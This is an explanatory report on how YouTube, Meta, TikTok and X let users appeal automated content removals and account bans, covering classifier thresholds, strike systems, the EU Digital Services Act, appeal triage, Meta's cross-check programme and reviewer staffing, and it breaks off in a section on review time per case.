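# How social media platforms handle appeals against automated removals and account bans

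## Automated moderation and the right to appeal

Content moderation is how social media platforms enforce the law and their own rules on what people post. On large platforms, software does much of this work. Computer models check posts as users upload them, remove some outright, pass others to human reviewers, and add to a record of violations that can lead to the loss of an account. Both the models and the reviewers make mistakes, so platforms let users ask for another review. A request to the platform itself is an internal appeal, called a complaint in EU law. The permanent loss of an account is an account ban, which Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) calls disablement, YouTube calls termination, and X (formerly Twitter) calls suspension.

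The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, obliges online platforms to let users appeal moderation decisions through internal channels. In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### One post, from upload to appeal

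Suppose a history teacher uploads a recorded lesson that includes a minute of archive footage from an extremist rally.

A platform's software first uses digital fingerprints to compare an upload with media the platform has already banned. YouTube removes re-uploads of videos it has already reviewed and found in violation. Meta also acts on near matches, and its *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three images. The first shows a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third looks almost the same, but two small wording changes make the headline true. A person can see that the screenshot should come down and the corrected version should stay up, but software that measures resemblance can easily get both wrong. If a platform has banned footage of a rally as propaganda,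 a match could take down a teacher's lesson that includes it, without any assessment of the teaching around it.

If nothing matches, the content goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely content or an account is to break a rule. At Meta, one model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, or sends it to a review team. YouTube automates decisions only when confidence is high, and says that in most cases its systems only flag a video for a trained reviewer, who looks at it before YouTube acts. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that most of the company's removals happen automatically. The two statements are hard to compare because YouTube is describing what happens to flagged videos, while Meta is describing how completed removals were made.

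The teacher's lesson is hard for any such system to judge because the offending minute really is extremist footage. YouTube's reviewers may leave up material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, but here that purpose is evident from the rest of the lesson, not the footage itself. Meta (2024) also lists unclear sentiment, complex language and imagery that depends on context as reasons to involve a human reviewer. This safeguard works only if the system flags the case as unclear, so a classifier that mislabels the lesson with high confidence will not send it for review.

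Software now makes the first decision in a larger share of cases. Facebook had long handled spam this way, and *How We Review Content* (Facebook, 2020) describes the extension of this approach to all types of violation, with automatic removal where a violation was extremely likely. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, March 2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" with more advanced models, each of which will take over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in Meta's own tests. Users can still appeal decisions on their content and accounts.

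After the platform removes the lesson, it notifies the teacher. YouTube sends an email that identifies the content, the policy it violated, the effect on the channel and the available next steps, including an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the lesson.

### The threshold

A classifier's score has no effect until someone at the platform sets a threshold above which the system removes posts without human review. The choice of threshold matters. In a hypothetical example, users upload a million posts in a day, 10,000 of them break a certain rule, and a classifier scores every post from 0 to 100.

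| Remove posts scoring above | Posts removed | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 4,300 |
| 70 | 9,600 | 8,500 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 2,800 more violations but also removes 800 more posts that broke no rules. Precision, the share of removals that were correct under the platform's own rules, falls from 95% to about 89%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule. 800 wrongful removals seem excessive for catching spam but perhaps tolerable for catching child abuse material. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better classifier could reduce both. The platform could also keep automatic removal at 90 and send posts scoring between 70 and 90 to reviewers, which is roughly what YouTube and Meta describe doing. In this example, reviewers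 would have to judge 3,600 posts a day for a single rule.

In 2020, the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, or let its automated systems "cast a wider net" and accept that some innocent videos would be removed. It chose the wider net, and removals more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. They more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy.

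The number of appeals also doubled, and the share that ended with the video back online rose from 25% to 50%. About four times as many videos were therefore restored, while removals slightly more than doubled, as one would expect if precision had fallen. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who believe they have a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 50% success rate does not mean that half of all removals were wrong.

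### Strikes

A wrongful removal usually harms the user beyond the loss of the post, because the platform also records a strike, a violation that counts towards penalties on the account.

At YouTube, a first violation typically brings only a warning. The next brings a strike and a week without uploading, a second strike within 90 days brings two weeks without posting, and a third in the same 90 days may lead YouTube to terminate the channel. Deleting the video does not remove the strike. On Facebook, under the rules in Meta's *Restricting accounts* as of November 2024, the first strike brings a warning, two to six strikes restrict particular features, the seventh blocks the user from creating content for a day, and ten or more do so for 30 days. Meta disables accounts that continue to break the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions, but does not say how many strikes this takes. When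 TikTok revised its rules, de Bailliencourt (2023) explained in *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* that strikes expire after 90 days. The number of strikes that leads to a ban depends on the policy violated and is lower for hateful ideologies than for harmless spam, but the announcement gave no figures.

A classifier that repeatedly misclassifies the same kind of video can bring a user closer to a ban with each removal. A history teacher who posts a term's worth of similar lessons could plausibly be banned this way. The main defence is to appeal each removal, because a successful appeal restores the post and clears the user's record. Meta withdraws the strike and any restriction that came with it, and TikTok does the same. YouTube went further during the 2020 episode and issued no strikes for videos removed without human review, except where it had very high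 confidence that they broke its rules.

Some violations lead to a ban without the usual series of strikes. YouTube may terminate a channel for a single case of severe abuse, and TikTok bans accounts on the first strike for threatening violence or showing child sexual abuse material. In these cases the user has no series of earlier removals to contest, so the appeal against the ban is their first chance to respond.

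### What users appeal against

When a user appeals a removal, the reviewer has to decide whether one piece of content broke one rule, which at least in principle can be done by looking at the post and reading the rule. An appeal against an account ban often also requires the reviewer to consider a history of strikes, some of which may be mistakes, or to judge the account's behaviour as a whole.

Until a June 2026 case, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, had ruled on individual pieces of content. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled. Two posts threatened a journalist with violence, and Meta also cited numerous other strikes from the preceding year. The Board agreed with the ban but objected that the framework for "egregious" cases was unclear and that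 Meta had no intermediate penalty, such as a long but temporary suspension, between a permanent ban and letting strikes accumulate. A reviewer who thinks a ban is too harsh therefore has few alternatives.

People also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. If the appeal succeeds, the platform takes down somebody else's content. EU law covers these appeals too, but they raise separate problems, so the discussion from here on covers only removals and bans.

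### How appeals arose

Until 2018, Facebook let people contest the removal of a profile, Page or Group, but not of an individual post. In April 2018, Bickert (2018) announced in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that users could appeal the removal of posts for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. At the user's request, Facebook's team would review the post again ("always by a person"), typically within 24 hours, and restore it if the removal was a mistake. Bickert, then Facebook's vice president of global policy management, described this as a first step. Facebook planned to extend appeals to other violation types and to reported content it had left up, and to let users supply context.

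YouTube wrote in *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* that it had relied on strikes and email notices since its earliest days. In 2020, it said it had always given creators a way to appeal.

A month after Facebook's announcement, a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for openness in content moderation. They called for appeals to be reviewed by a person or panel not involved in the initial decision, for users to be able to present additional information, and for results to include enough reasoning for users to understand them. Facebook's new process only partly met these standards. Facebook promised review by a person but did not specify that it would be a different person, and it was still planning to let users add context. A year later, *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies*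 (2019) found that the three companies had made more progress on notice and appeals than on publishing numbers, where they fell "woefully short". All of these measures were voluntary, so platforms remained free to narrow their appeals.

### What the law requires

The DSA ended that freedom in the EU. It applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to the European Parliament. It took effect in stages. The European Commission designated the first very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, in April 2023, and the Act has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 20 requires online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and distribute it to the public, to offer appeals. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they count as very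 large. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all count as very large.

In the text the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, Article 20 requires a platform to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of a decision. Users can complain about the removal or reduced visibility of content, the suspension or termination of an account or of the service, and limits on earning money from content. The complaint system must be easy to access and must help people submit a properly substantiated complaint. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" and reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must not rely on software alone to decide a complaint, and it must send the user a reasoned decision that mentions further remedies, including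 out-of-court dispute settlement.

Article 20 does not specify how many days "timely" allows. Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that a duty to reverse decisions implies a duty to keep the content, so a platform may disable a post immediately but should permanently delete it only after the appeal period ends. On Husovec's reading, labels and warnings attached to a post fall outside Article 20 because they are not among the restrictions it lists.

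The right to appeal also depends on Article 17, which requires the platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts and the rule the platform relied on, any use of automation, and the routes of redress. Deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam) is exempt, so a user whose post the platform mistakes for spam may get no explanation, although Husovec holds that the user can still appeal.

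Article 20 covers decisions under a platform's own terms as well as decisions about illegality. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is narrower. Section 21 requires services that host user content to run an accessible complaints procedure, but the only complaints about removals that every such service must accept are those about content it took down as illegal. Wider duties apply to services that children are likely to use and to a designated class of larger services.

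The US Constitution limits what a legislature could impose on platforms. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, wrote in 2017 that under the First Amendment the government "can do very little to regulate speech online". American users therefore depend largely on the appeals that platforms choose to offer.

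## Filing an appeal: eligibility, deadlines and evidence

A user normally starts an appeal from the notice explaining the platform's decision. They follow a link or open a menu, ask for another review, and may get a chance to say why. A ban complicates this because the user has to appeal from an account that no longer works normally. YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X handle that problem differently, and they also have different deadlines and rules on what users can submit.

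### YouTube

If YouTube removes the history teacher's lesson, the teacher can appeal in YouTube Studio, the dashboard where creators manage their channels. Deleting the video first forfeits the appeal, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*. For a removed thumbnail or playlist, the user appeals through a form that YouTube sends by email.

If YouTube terminates the whole channel, the teacher loses the dashboard but can still appeal. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the teacher signs in, selects "Begin Review" and may have to complete a verification step. The teacher then reads the reason for the termination, starts the appeal, gives a contact email address and explains in writing why the decision was wrong. These steps include no way to attach a file. Anyone who cannot complete them can use a separate web form.

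A YouTube user has one year from the date of a termination to appeal it. YouTube limits how many times a user can appeal the same termination but does not state the limit. It also promises no fixed response time, although YouTube Studio shows an anticipated review time once the user has filed. YouTube emails the outcome to the user.

YouTube has a fuller appeal procedure for suspension from the YouTube Partner Program, a lighter penalty that leaves a channel online but ends the income it earns from its videos through the programme. Some suspended creators can appeal with a video of up to five minutes showing how they film and edit their work, and YouTube promises a decision within 14 days. If YouTube announces the suspension in advance, appealing in the seven days before the scheduled date delays it until YouTube decides. Creators who miss that window have 21 days after the suspension to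 appeal, and those whose appeals fail can apply to rejoin 90 days after the suspension.

A creator who loses the whole channel has much longer to appeal, but cannot submit a video, is not promised a response within 14 days and gets no pause during the appeal, even though termination also ends the channel's income. This is probably because YouTube would have far more terminations to review. It must approve channels before they join the programme, but anyone can open a channel, including spammers who would appeal every termination.

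### Facebook and Instagram

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU, users can request another review when Meta removes their content, reduces its reach or restricts their account, whether Meta acted under local law or its own rules. Meta confirms that it has received the appeal and later sends a decision. If it upholds the original decision, the user may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board.

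Meta reports a median decision time of 54 minutes for appeals by the owners of content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. This is much faster than the 24 hours that Facebook described as typical in 2018, but Meta does not commit to deciding future appeals as quickly. Meta also does not report how long the slower half of appeals took. The figure combines removed comments with disabled accounts, so it is a poor guide to how long a banned user will wait.

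### TikTok and X

When TikTok removes content, it notifies the user of the reason, the relevant guideline and how to appeal, according to TikTok's *Content violations and bans*. Users can also appeal account bans, according to the Global Forum for Media Development's guidance on the platform's rules. Advertisers have 180 days after notification to appeal and can appeal each decision only once, with a qualification for those in the EU. In some cases, they do not get the full 180 days.

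X tells users to log in to the suspended account and file the appeal in a new browser tab. The form fills in the username and email address automatically and has a text field for describing the problem, according to TweetDelete, which sells a tool for deleting posts. X replies by email. It may also ask the user to verify a phone number, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April.

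X requires suspended users to file an appeal before they can close their accounts, so some of the appeals it receives presumably come from people who don't want to return.

Platforms can also restore accounts without a successful appeal. According to PiunikaWeb, X fixed a fault that had caused a wave of suspensions, then reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. By then, many users had spent days or weeks on individual appeals.

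The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a point that remains unclear, and "EU minimum" means the six months that the DSA requires.

| Appeal against | Deadline and attempts | Reasons and evidence | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube channel termination | One year; limited attempts | Written reasons | Estimate shown after filing |
| YouTube Partner Program suspension | 7 days before or 21 days after; one attempt | Short video, for eligible channels | 14 days |
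| Facebook or Instagram removal or ban | EU minimum | Text and three files, due in the EU by the end of March 2027 | Median of 0.9 hours in early 2025 |
| TikTok decision on an advertiser | 180 days; generally one attempt | — | — |
| TikTok removal or ban | EU minimum | — | — |
| X suspension | EU minimum | Written description | — |

### How users lose the chance to appeal

Some users never get a second decision because they cannot file an appeal or they file it in the wrong place. YouTube's ordinary appeal covers violations of its Community Guidelines, so a user who finds no working appeal option may have lost the video for another reason, such as copyright. A user can contest a mistaken copyright claim by sending a counter notification, which starts a legal process. Users whose channels were terminated over copyright can still send one, but they cannot use the web form and must use email,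 fax or post.

Access to the account is another obstacle. X's instructions only work if the suspended user can still log in, so they don't help someone who has lost the password or been hacked. PiunikaWeb (2022) reported in August that Twitter's appeal form was also rejecting users who could log in, with a message that it could not process their request because their account was locked, even though the lock was what they wanted to contest. One of them had been locked out after changing the birthday on the account. YouTube's arrangement is safer because a terminated user keeps a limited sign-in and has a separate form as a fallback.

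YouTube users whose accounts have been terminated can no longer download their videos. A teacher who kept no copies, for example, has to explain from memory why the lessons were educational. YouTube may still have the videos, but the teacher cannot check what the disputed passage showed or quote the commentary around it.

Deadlines matter most to people who learn of a decision late. YouTube allows one year from the date of termination, but some users find out only when they next sign in to Studio. A teacher who uploads lessons every September could easily lose most of the year this way. The DSA's six months run from the day the platform informs the user, so EU users who find out late should not lose time unless the platform had already sent an effective notice. The seven-day deadline for a Partner Program appeal is far easier to miss, but a creator who misses it can still appeal within 21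 days after the suspension.

After YouTube terminates a channel, its owner may not use, own or create any other. The ban extends to channels the person already had and to channels in which they appear repeatedly or prominently. If YouTube terminated a teacher's channel by mistake, it could therefore also close a school's channel where the teacher presents most of the videos. The school may have broken no rule about content, so an appeal that defends its videos would not address the reason for the closure. To get its channel back, the school needs the teacher to win the original appeal, or YouTube to accept that the school's channel is not a way around the ban.

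A mistaken link is even harder to contest. If YouTube wrongly links the teacher to a stranger's terminated channel, the teacher cannot appeal that termination and has to show that there is no connection, perhaps without knowing why YouTube made the link.

The number of wrongly banned users who drop out before filing an appeal is hard to estimate. Meta reports that Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them by automated means, and received 3.8 million appeals against terminations. Nearly all the terminations were for what Meta calls account integrity. Most of these were presumably fake accounts whose operators opened new ones instead of appealing, so the gap between terminations and appeals is a poor measure of how many genuine users gave up. The figures do not separate people who could not find the appeal form from spammers who did not bother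 with it.

### Appeals without an explanation

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of its duty to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission had investigated together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users explain their case or provide supporting evidence, according to the news site EUbusiness. The Commission considered that this made appeals less effective, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported.

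When an appeal form has no text field, the person or system deciding the appeal has only the post, the rule and the platform's own records, which the first decision already used. That is enough if the first decision misread something visible. For example, if a classifier mistakes a photograph of sand dunes for nudity, a person who looks at the photograph will see the mistake without an explanation from the user.

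Another review is not enough when the first decision lacked a fact. Suppose a hacker takes over an account and uses it to send scam messages. The platform's records correctly show that the account sent them, so any careful reviewer with only those records would probably uphold the ban. The owner may have an email alert about a changed password or a police report that would settle the matter, but can't submit it through a form with only a "request review" button. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission raised a similar case, in which users could not attach documents to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

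Appeal processes that let users press a button but not submit an explanation are a bigger problem for bans than for removals, because bans more often depend on who controls an account and the reasons for its activity. Such processes are also hard to reconcile with the DSA's duty to reverse a decision when a complaint gives sufficient grounds, since users have no way to state their grounds.

Platforms have reasons to be wary of open text, since someone has to read it, spammers can write it too, and people can forge documents. These risks justify checking what users submit, but a platform that refuses all explanations will reliably get cases like the hacked account wrong.

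Meta has since agreed to change the form. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from the company legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Facebook and Instagram users in the EU will be able to explain an appeal in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The commitments do not oblige Meta to offer these options outside the EU.

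Meta avoided a possible fine through this agreement, and the Commission closed this part of the case. The Commission told netzpolitik.org, the German news site Ströbele Romero writes for, that the closure was not a finding that Meta complies with all the relevant rules, and that the Commission could open new proceedings.

Ströbele Romero doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough for people whose accounts Meta has wrongly banned, since Meta appears to use automation in handling appeals as well as in moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told the site that the group had documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. Because people chose to bring these reports to a campaign group, the reports cannot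 show how often such attempts fail. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how automation will be used, and the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

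## How appeals are ranked, routed and closed

When a platform receives more appeals than its reviewers can handle, it has to triage them, deciding which ones to review, in what order, and who will review them. An appeal at the bottom of a long queue may never reach a human reviewer.

Much of the public information about triage concerns Meta, partly because of the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* from December 2022, for which the Board asked the company 74 questions. Meta's published rules mostly describe how it reviews posts that users have reported or its own systems have flagged, so any account of how it ranks appeals relies partly on inference.

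### What moves a case up the queue

By 2020, Facebook was using software to rank posts for review instead of taking reports in chronological order. Meta says the three main factors are how much harm a post could cause, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Under the older approach, reviewers often spent too much time on reports of posts that were mild or clearly within the rules.

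This order makes sense for a post that is still online, because more people see it with every hour of delay. It makes less sense for appeals against removals, where the post is already down and delay mainly harms users whose posts the platform removed by mistake. A queue designed for those users would start with the removals most likely to be wrong, which is nearly the reverse of starting with the posts most likely to break the rules.

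Meta has two systems for finding probable mistakes. Cross-check gives some posts extra review before Meta removes them. A queue called HIPO holds posts that Meta may have removed wrongly, but reviewers get to them only "where capacity allows", according to the legal database CYRILLA. The table compares the published factors, with a dash where Meta does not list one.

| Factor | Ordinary review | Cross-check | HIPO |
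|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm the post could cause | Severity of the penalty | — |
| Reach | Speed of sharing | Predicted reach | Predicted views |
| Likelihood | Probable violations first | Probable mistakes first | Probable mistakes first |
| Topic | — | Trending or sensitive | Trending or sensitive |
| Account | — | Who posted it | Who posted it |

Meta probably uses similar signals to rank ordinary appeals. If so, the history teacher's appeal would rank low, since the lesson has few viewers, the topic is not trending and the account is not prominent. It could rank even lower if Meta estimates the chance of a mistake from the same score that led to the removal, because a lesson that the classifier confidently mislabelled would look like a probable violation.

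These signals suit account bans even less. A post's predicted reach is a poor measure of what a user loses when an account is banned, since the account may hold years of photographs or provide an income.

### Who gets the case

Before ranking cases, Meta's software sends them to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). A case in a language that few reviewers speak can therefore wait longer than an equally urgent one in another language. Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers who know the language, but waiting for one can significantly delay a decision. It sometimes relies on translation tools instead.

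Routing also affects which rules a reviewer can apply. Meta reserves some exceptions for specialist teams, including those for newsworthy posts and for posts that break the letter of a rule but not its purpose. When the Oversight Board examined Meta's cross-check system, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement reached these teams through it. A general reviewer could therefore correctly reject an appeal under the rules available to them, even though a specialist would have restored the post.

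In some cases, Meta asks several reviewers and follows the majority. The number of reviewers depends on factors such as how widely the post has spread and how much harm it could do. This should make decisions on prominent posts more accurate, but it takes reviewers away from other cases.

Meta told the Board that it could not allow appeals against removals of certain sensitive or illegal material, such as content that violates its child sexual exploitation policy. It also said it was extending appeals to more types of decision, starting with users in the EU, the UK and India by the end of 2023.

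### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose a platform can review 1,000 appeals a day but receives 900 high-priority and 300 low-priority ones, and reviewers always finish the high-priority appeals first. That leaves 100 reviews a day for low-priority appeals, so their backlog grows by 200 a day. The table compares how long a user with a low-priority appeal would wait under this system and in a single queue where reviewers take all appeals in order of arrival.

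| Day of filing | Appeals already waiting | Wait under strict priority | Wait in a single queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
| 30 | 6,000 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 90 | 18,000 | 180 days | 18 days |

Under strict priority, low-priority appeals can wait indefinitely. If high-priority appeals rise to 1,000 a day, reviewers stop reaching the others. A single queue also gets longer every day, but it spreads the delay across all appeals.

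A median decision time can hide this problem. In the example, reviewers decide 900 of each day's 1,000 appeals on the day users file them, so the median stays under a day while other users wait months. Meta's median of 54 minutes for appeals in the EU could hide long waits in the same way.

A platform can add reviewers or reduce the number of cases they see. Meta has spared its reviewers some cases by using large language models, general text models that can apply a written policy to a post. It uses them to take posts out of review queues when it is sure the posts break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

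Another option is to close appeals that have waited too long. If the platform in the example closes low-priority appeals after 14 days, the backlog levels off at about 4,200 and nobody waits longer than two weeks. But reviewers still see only 100 of the 300 low-priority appeals that arrive each day. The other 200 are closed without review, and the original decisions stand.

### Cross-check

Cross-check is an example of strict priority in practice. It automatically gives some users an extra review before Meta enforces a decision, so it is not an appeal. Other users have to ask for a review after a removal.

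Meta started cross-check in 2013 to avoid mistakes that would be especially damaging. It drew up lists of accounts, including those of politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, celebrities and valuable advertisers. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The Wall Street Journal had published internal documents about cross-check in September, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

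In the system the Board examined, a post from a listed account normally stayed up after Meta's software or a reviewer found a violation, and a regional team then reviewed it. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, a specialist team reviewed it again. Difficult cases could go on to legal and policy staff and finally to senior executives. A post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it, but a single finding of no violation ended the process and left it up.

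Cross-check also covers penalties on accounts. Meta told the Board that too many strikes generally lead to a restriction or ban, "which will itself prompt a cross-check review". A person who catches a mistaken ban before it takes effect can spare the user the problems of appealing from a disabled account.

In late 2021, Meta began to extend cross-check to posts from accounts that were not on the lists. Software selected these posts using the factors in the earlier table, giving the most weight to topic and account. The regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first and could review the selected posts only in their remaining time. If nobody reached a selected post within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta applied the original penalty.

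Meta guaranteed review to listed accounts but let some of the selected posts time out, even though reviewers found mistakes more consistently among the selected posts. About 70% to 80% of the selected posts that reviewers reached broke no rule, according to figures Meta gave the Oversight Board in 2022. For listed accounts, the share ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods. The posts that timed out presumably had lower scores than those that reviewers reached, so fewer of them may have been mistakes. Still, the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of posts this way.

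Posts from listed accounts did not time out, but one waited 222 days. Meta aimed for the regional teams to finish within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the possible violation. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria.

These delays benefited the account holders, whose posts stayed up in the meantime, but harmed other people. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the post stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. Ordinary users who appeal a removal are hurt by the same shortage of reviewers, because their posts stay down while they wait.

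The Board recommended that Meta hire enough reviewers to match the workload, stop running cross-check with a backlog, stop automatically putting listed accounts first, and consider reserving some specialist time for posts selected by software. In a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) reported that Meta would fully implement 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations, partly implement 15, take no further action on five and assess whether one was feasible. On priority, Meta promised only to explore giving both listed accounts and software-selected posts reviewers who could apply all its policies.

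Meta later reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolution was 96% lower than in the previous six months. More or faster reviews could explain the drop, but so could cases timing out, since Meta had told the Board that it would explore also using time limits for listed accounts when volumes surged. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how it could extend cross-check to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

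### The 2020 pandemic

In spring 2020, Facebook and YouTube suddenly lost much of their review capacity, and they handled appeals very differently.

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March and gave priority to the most harmful content. Users could still register their disagreement with a removal, but Facebook warned that "we likely won't review content a second time", according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. In the second quarter, recorded appeals fell to nearly zero in every category on Facebook and to zero on Instagram. Meanwhile, Facebook expanded its automated detection and acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million in the first quarter.

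The digital rights group EFF used Facebook's figures to examine what happened when Instagram removed posts as terrorist content:

| Instagram, 2020 | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | About 440,000 | More than 380,000 |
| Removals appealed | About 8,100 | 0 |
| Restored after an appeal | 500 | 0 |
| Restored without an appeal | 190 | 70 |

If users had appealed and won at the same rate in the second quarter as in the first, they would have recovered more than 400 posts. This is a small fraction of the removals, but EFF notes that automated systems often remove evidence of war crimes and human rights violations because they cannot reliably tell it apart from terrorist content.

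Platforms can also correct mistakes without appeals. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, none in response to an appeal. It had presumably found errors that affected many posts at once. Such corrections are less likely to help a user whose post the software misread for an unusual reason.

The zero for Instagram leaves out objections that Meta did not count as appeals. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook had reviewed many of these objections and restored content when appropriate, but gave no number. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company excluded them from its appeal figures until the second quarter of 2022 because it did not regard an objection without an opportunity for review as an appeal. It now counts objections that lead to another review but still excludes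 those that do not, as in many spam cases, so declining to review an objection lowers Meta's published number of appeals.

YouTube kept appeals open and assigned extra resources to them. MyJoyOnline reported that appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos in the second quarter, so its reversal rate, the share of decided appeals that succeed, was about 50%.

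The share of removals that users appealed hardly changed. YouTube removed more than 11 million videos in the second quarter, up from six million in the first, according to the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, which puts the appeal rate just below 3% in both quarters. Many of the removals carried no strike, so users may have had less reason to appeal even if more removals were wrong.

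In the first quarter, Facebook users appealed about 180,000 removals for terrorist content alone, more than all the appeals YouTube received over video removals. That volume makes it easier to understand why Facebook largely stopped offering appeals, but it did so just when it was relying more on software to remove posts.

### Automatic closure

As a pandemic measure, Meta used software to close review jobs before a person saw them. The software selected jobs by various criteria and kept potentially "high-risk" reports open, according to the Oversight Board. The Board's "Holocaust Denial" decision shows that the software was still in use three years later, when it closed an appeal.

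In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme that questioned whether six million Jews could have been murdered in the Holocaust. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial the following month, but the post stayed up. Users reported it six times. Meta's systems handled four of the reports automatically, either finding no violation or closing them under the pandemic rules. Human reviewers considered the other two, one before the ban and one after it, and found no violation either time.

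A user reported a post in May 2023 and appealed when Meta left it up. Meta closed the appeal automatically. The user then took the case to the Oversight Board, which ruled that the post broke Meta's rules and criticised the company for still applying pandemic measures after the World Health Organization had declared the emergency over.

Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024, gives a different explanation. Meta had changed how the software worked but kept an internal "COVID-19" label because it would have been technically difficult to remove. Meta said it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage of reviewers, and acknowledged that its answers to the Board could have been clearer. It did not say it had stopped closing appeals automatically. Users whose appeals go through this software now receive a message saying that Meta's technology made a standard decision.

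The appeal in this case concerned a post that Meta had left up. But Meta said the pandemic software closed "certain appeal jobs that were not prioritized for review", which could also include appeals against removals and bans.

Software can close an appeal for ranking too low without assessing whether the original decision was right, which makes this different from rejecting the appeal on a classifier's score. A user told only that technology made the decision cannot tell which happened. In the EU, either practice would be hard to reconcile with the DSA's ban on deciding complaints by software alone.

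## Reviewer numbers and time per case

How many appeals a platform's staff can review depends on how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each case. A simple formula gives the staff it needs:

reviewers needed = appeals per day × handling time ÷ productive hours per reviewer per day

Handling time is the time a reviewer spends on one case. Productive hours exclude breaks, training and meetings.

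Suppose users file 100,000 appeals a day and each reviewer has six productive hours a day. At one minute each, the appeals take about 1,667 hours, so the platform needs 278 reviewers on duty each day. At five minutes each, it needs 1,389. If reviewers work five days a week, covering all seven days means employing about 389 people at one minute per appeal, or 1,945 at five minutes.

TikTok received about 82,000 appeals a day in the EU in the second half of 2025, based on monthly figures in Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of platforms' transparency reports.

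### What a reviewer can do in a minute

Suppose the history teacher's lesson lasts 40 minutes. A reviewer with one minute can watch only the archive footage that the classifier flagged, so they see the extremist rally without the teaching around it. With five minutes, they could also watch the commentary before and after the footage and read the teacher's appeal.

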